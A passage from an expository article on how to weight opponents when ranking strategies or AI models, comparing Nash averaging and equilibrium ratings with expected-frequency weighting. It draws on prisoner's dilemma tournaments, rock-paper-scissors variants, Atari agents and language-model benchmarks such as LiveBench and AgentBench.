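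The first section's pool shows the effect, because TFT and Grudger behave identically there and so count as exact copies.

| Strategy | Average per match, without Grudger | Average per match, with Grudger | Deviation rating, with or without Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 23.0 | 24.8 | −3.3 |
| Always-cooperate | 20.0 | 22.5 | −6.0 |
| Always-defect | 24.7 | 22.0 | −3.3 |
| Grudger | – | 24.8 | −3.3 |

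Adding Grudger moves always-defect from first to last on average points but does not change the deviation ratings. This stability may not be an improvement. If Grudger's arrival means that an agent will meet more opponents who punish defection, the average should change. The ratings are also based on a pattern of play that nobody would expect in a real population. About 60% of the time, the coordinator has one player always defect against a partner who always cooperates, and the rest of the time it has both play TFT.

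The guarantee would also stop applying to Grudger if someone entered an opponent against which Grudger and TFT score differently, like the ones described in the first section.

Marris and colleagues applied their method to LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. Four models with different strengths tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tie is a reasonable answer if nobody knows which tasks matter most, but it doesn't help a user who does know.

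### A strategy that nobody entered

Like CoopEval's replicator-based scoring, these rules only reweight the entrants that are present and use no information about opponents outside the pool. A rule can therefore resist duplicates without predicting results against new opponents, and vice versa.

A new entrant that isn't a copy can still change the ranking. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. When the well joins, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each of paper, scissors and the well, and none on rock. Rock falls from a four-way tie (counting both copies of scissors) to last place, with a score of −1/3, and no one could have predicted this from the original results.

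Lanctot and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and the equilibrium gave weight to only four of the games. When they added scores from a human player and from an agent that acted at random, the human replaced one of the four agents tied for first. The equilibrium again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was among the original four. Under the voting rules, the eight original agents kept almost the same order.

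A ranking rule that ignores exact copies would not have fully protected the 2004 tournament either. It would count a hundred identical helpers as one, but Southampton used two kinds of helper, and a team could easily make every helper slightly different. In the experiments by Rogers and colleagues, even a single helper raised TFT from sixth to second.

Another approach is to vary the pool instead of looking for ideal weights. In *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, Li, Hingston and Kendall propose judging strategies over many competitions with randomly chosen participants. Like the random fields drawn from the Axelrod-Python library, these competitions only test strategies against new mixes of known opponents.

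### Equilibrium weights or expected frequencies?

The main argument for equilibrium weights is that the number of times a strategy appears in a tournament may reflect only how many programs a team chose to submit, or how many versions of an agent a laboratory had available. Marris and colleagues make a similar point about Chatbot Arena, whose users may not represent everyone who uses language models. With equilibrium weights, organisers can accept every entry without deciding which ones are redundant.

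Equilibrium ratings also make sense when opponents adapt. If scissors is common, people will switch to rock, and then others will switch to paper, so an advantage based on today's mix may not last. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest rating. The models specialised in the skills that the prompts tested most often when rated with Elo, but improved across a wider range of skills when rated with equilibrium ratings.

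Users usually want to know how well an agent will do against the opponents it is likely to meet, which is the case for weighting opponents by expected frequency. If half of those opponents play scissors and the rest are split evenly between rock and paper, rock earns an average of 0.25 a match, scissors 0 and paper −0.25. Nash averaging rates all three equally, which is misleading for as long as the mix lasts. Repeated entrants are informative when they reflect how often an opponent will turn up. For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let the evaluator set the weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes this control away.

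Equilibrium weights can also discard results that matter. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as using databases and browsing the web. GPT-4 came first on seven of them, but Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, online shopping, and the rest on household tasks. This left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lead.

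The choice of weights depends on how much the evaluator knows about future opponents and whether those opponents will react. A company that records which agents its own agent deals with should usually weight opponents by how often they appear, after removing copies that exist only because of how the test was assembled. Equilibrium weights are more useful when anyone can enter and the organisers have no such records.
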